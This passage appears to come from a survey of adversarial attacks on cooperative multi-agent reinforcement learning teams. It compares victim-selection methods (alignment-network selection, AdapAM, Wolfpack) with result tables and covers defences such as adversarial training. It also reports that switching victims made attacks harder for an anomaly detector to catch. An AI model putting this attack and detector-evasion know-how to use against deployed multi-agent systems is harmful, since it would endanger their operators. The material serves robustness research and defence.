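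Another set of maps is meant to show how one attacked agent affects its teammates. Their published formula includes only the share of the team under attack, so the result would be the same whichever agent the attacker chose. The maps show which agents suffer most from a bad teammate, not which agents have the most influence.

### Choosing from observations alone

The attacker in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* can read the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or networks. It trains an "alignment network" $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations $o_{-i}$ of all the others. The main attack, Misalign, perturbs the observations to make these predictions as wrong as possible, on the theory that agents with conflicting pictures of the world can't coordinate. To attack only $m$ agents, it chooses those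 with the lowest prediction error:

$$K = \arg\min_{|S| = m} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert f(o_{-i}) - o_i \rVert_2^2$$

The sum has a separate term for each agent, so the attacker only has to sort the terms. The rationale is that the chosen agents see what most of the team agrees on, so perturbing them should disrupt this agreement. But they may not be the best victims, because teammates who can predict what an agent sees may also know enough to do its job. The score doesn't directly measure how easy an agent is to fool, how much its errors harm the team or how much influence it has, so researchers have to test by experiment whether it picks good victims.

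The paper applies the selection rule to a different attack, the Hadamard attack, which adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each victim's input without using any observations. The patterns for different victims are perpendicular, such as $(\epsilon, \epsilon, \epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The attack normally chooses its victims at random. Choosing them with the alignment network instead increased the loss by an average of 11.5% of the normal return in a food-gathering task, 6.2% in a robot warehouse and 6.3% in StarCraft.

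The additional loss varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives this loss, again as a percentage of the normal return, for three perturbation sizes. These were 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 for food gathering and 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15 for the other tasks. A negative number means that attacking random victims caused a larger loss.

| Task | Victims | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
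|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food gathering, all agents needed | 1 of 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Food gathering, all agents needed | 2 of 3 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Warehouse | 2 of 4 | −3.3 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| StarCraft, 10 against 11 | 3 of 10 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCraft, 10 against 11 | 7 of 10 | 14.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 |

In the second row, selection makes a very large difference even though there are only three pairs to choose from, so the number of possible sets is a poor predictor of how much selection matters. In the last row, selection helps only with the smallest budget.

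### Changing victims during an episode

AdapAM attacks one agent at each step and can switch victims between steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, train it by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the team's reward. One network uses the state of the game to choose the victim, and another chooses the action that the attack should make the victim take. On a StarCraft map with 27 agents and 36 actions each, this means choosing from 27 options and then from 36, instead of from 972 combinations. AdapAM can also learn to choose a victim whose mistake will cause harm only later, which c-MBA can't do because it predicts only one step ahead.

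The attacker doesn't have the victims' networks, so it computes the false observations on copies trained to imitate their recorded behaviour.

The table shows the percentage of games won by teams trained with QMIX. The evolutionary attack is a successor to Zhou and Liu's method, and the fixed-victim attack comes from Lin and colleagues.

| Map | Agents | No attack | AdapAM | Evolutionary selection | Fixed victim | Noise on all agents |
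|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 8m | 8 | 100 | 0 | 17 | 32 | 6 |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100 | 22 | 30 | 43 | 16 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94 | 28 | 31 | 47 | 23 |

AdapAM beat the fixed-victim attack on every map. But on the two largest maps, random noise on all the agents did more damage than a carefully chosen attack on one agent at a time. The noise's biggest change to any input was also at least twice as large on every map. The attacks differ in how they choose actions and compute perturbations, so the table doesn't show how much of AdapAM's advantage comes from choosing the victim. Running AdapAM with a fixed or random victim, but otherwise unchanged, would measure that.

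AdapAM attacks one agent at a time, but over an episode it may attack every agent in the team, so the attacker must be able to tamper with every agent's observations. An attacker with a fixed victim needs access to only one agent's observations. This difference matters little if all the observations pass through one network, but a lot if the attacker has to break into each robot separately.

With full access, the best rule for switching victims does at least as much damage as the best fixed choice, since it could always keep the same victim. A bad switching rule can still do worse, as the c-MBA experiments show. But switching may make an attack harder to notice. Chen and colleagues used a detector that looks for unusual actions and measured its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed attacks and false alarms. On the map with 27 agents, the detector scored 0.62 against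 the fixed-victim attack and 0.36 against AdapAM.

### Following the agents that help

The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses one victim to find the next ones. It changes actions directly and needs the team's mixing network:

1. Choose a random agent and replace its action with the one that gives the lowest team Q-value.
2. Predict which teammates will respond most to this.
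3. Replace those teammates' actions for the next three steps.

To make the prediction, the attacker calculates how much the first attack lowered the team's Q-value, and then how one training update based on that drop would change each teammate's own Q-values. A softmax turns the old and new Q-values into probabilities, and the attacker picks the teammates whose probabilities change the most. This predicts what an agent will do next only indirectly, because it relies on a training update and a finished team no longer trains.

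In one battle, the method nevertheless picked sensible targets: the medic about to heal the first victim, a unit protecting it, and two units shooting at its attackers. When the four nearest agents were chosen instead, the medic and the protector were left out, and those two saved the first victim.

The comparison below gives the average percentage of games won across six StarCraft maps. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' Q-values, and QPLEX is a more flexible relative. The single-victim attack also learns when and whom to attack, but it changes only one agent's action at a time.

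| Team trained with | No attack | Random attack | Single-victim attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| VDN | 95.6 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 44.1 |
| QPLEX | 98.4 | 62.3 | 57.2 | 33.1 |

The attacks had the same number of steps, but Wolfpack could change several actions at once. In the battle of eight soldiers against eight, it changed up to ten actions in four steps, while the single-victim attack changed at most four. Part of its advantage therefore comes from being allowed to change more actions.

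The two maps with three agents per side give a fairer comparison, because Wolfpack has only one follow-up victim there. Against QMIX, Wolfpack cut the win rate to 31.0% on one of these maps, compared with 66.5% for the single-victim attack. On the other map it was weaker, and the team still won 84.4% of games, compared with 72.4% under the single-victim attack. Across both maps and all three training algorithms, Wolfpack did more damage in five of six comparisons, but in two of those five the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Also attacking the helpers therefore seems useful, but less so than the averages suggest.

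The choice of the first victim mattered less. Starting with the agent whose mistake most lowered the team's Q-value made the attack only slightly stronger than starting with a random agent, and only on some maps. Choosing the predicted helpers did more damage than choosing the first victim's nearest neighbours.

### How much selection adds

How much an attacker gains by choosing victims rather than picking them at random depends on how the losses are spread over the team. Suppose that losses add up, and that in a team of ten, attacking one particular agent lowers the team's score by 10 points and attacking any of the others lowers it by 1. With one victim, the best choice lowers the score by 10 and a random one by 1.9 on average. With five victims, the losses are 14 and 9.5, and with ten, choosing gains nothing because every agent is attacked. If five agents account for a loss of 2 each and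 the other five for none, the gain from choosing is largest with five victims. The results from Battle look more like this second case. With 144 agents, the best selection beat a random one by 225 points with 18 victims and by 1,029 with 72.

Choosing the victim carefully helps little when attacking any one agent is enough to defeat the team. In the attack on one Stalker, even random actions made the team lose nearly every game, so a better choice of victim could hardly have lowered the win rate further. Careful choice also helps little when the agents are interchangeable, or when the attack is too weak to fool the agents the team depends on most.

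A single random set of agents is a weak baseline for judging a selection method, because an attacker with a simulator can test many random sets and keep the most damaging one. The most damaging of 300 random sets has a 95% chance of being in the top 1% of all sets, regardless of team size. That may be good enough if many sets do similar damage, but it is less reliable if the damage depends on one particular pair of agents. In a team of 100, only about one in 495 sets of five agents contains a given pair, so 300 random sets have only a 45% chance of including it. Comparing a selection method with the most damaging of several hundred random sets would therefore show whether the method finds combinations that trial and error would miss.

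### Retrained teams and defenders

A ranking of agents may become outdated when developers retrain the team. Identical soldiers can take on different roles in different training runs, so agent 3 may lead the attack in one team and stay at the back in another. A ranking by position, such as "taxis near the centre", is more likely to stay valid than one by agent number. In the Wolfpack experiments, attackers from separate training runs still did a lot of damage, which suggests that the selection rule carries over to a newly trained team. The experiments don't show that the same agents remain the most vulnerable, because the first victim was random and the attacker worked out the helpers each time.

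The evidence is similar when the attack changes. The alignment network's choices usually, but not always, made the Hadamard attack stronger. Li, Mao and colleagues report that their method also beat the alternatives when the attacker had only partial control of the victims. Neither result shows that one list of vulnerable agents is right for every attack, and the examples of the scout, the carrier and the leader illustrate why one may not be.

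Defenders can use the same methods to find weak points before an attacker does. Li, Mao and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool, noting that developers can record their own team's behaviour more easily than an outsider can. But protecting only the highest-ranked agents isn't enough. If the defender of robots A, B and C made C impossible to attack, the team would still lose 10 when A and B were attacked together. Defenders also have to test groups of agents that back each other up, and repeat the search after adding protection.

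Attacks can also be used in training. The Wolfpack study includes a defence called WALL, which trains QMIX teams under the Wolfpack attack. These teams won 93.4% of their games under that attack and 93.6% under the single-victim attack. Teams trained against single-victim attackers won 87.5% under that kind of attack but only 59.1% under Wolfpack. Practice against Wolfpack partly explains the WALL teams' result under it, but they had not practised against the single-victim attack.

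Training made teams more robust when the first victim was chosen at random than when it was always the agent whose mistake most lowered the team's Q-value, because random choices exposed the team to more varied attacks. Stronger attacks didn't always improve training. In the eight-against-eight battle, training worked best with three follow-up victims, and the team learned less well with four.
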